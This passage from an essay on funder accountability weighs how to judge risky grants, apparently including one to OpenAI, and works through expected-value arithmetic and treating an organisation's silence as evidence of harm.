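Critics can object that almost no bet will meet this standard, however much damage it did. The people accused hold most of the documents, and some have signed agreements not to talk, so the charge is harder to prove against an organisation that publishes less. One critic of the OpenAI grant argues that people who face no repercussions for terrible decisions have nothing at stake in the next one, and wants independent reviewers to re-examine every major decision those people took part in.

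The objection is partly right, because a strict standard will miss some real sign reversals. But a looser one would mislabel bets that did good and discourage people from making worthwhile risky bets. Bennett notes that evaluators demand more certainty when a mistake in either direction would be more serious, and both mistakes are serious here.

But caution about future bets, like withholding power from people, requires much less proof than blame for past ones. Suppose the evidence leaves a 40% chance that grants of a certain kind do harm, with the payoffs used earlier of +10 for success and −20 for harm. Another such grant has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. The funder should refuse it, even though the last one probably did good. Alternatively, the funder could lower the chance of harm by asking for a contract that protects the laboratory's non-profit status.

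An organisation's silence about a bet can be evidence that the bet did harm. Suppose people would publish their records half the time if their bet went well and a fifth of the time if it went badly. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 in favour of harm. If a confidentiality agreement binds both groups equally, the ratio is 1 and silence isn't evidence either way. A funder who wants to be judged fairly could therefore insist, before paying, on the right to publish, after a fixed number of years, what its board member did.
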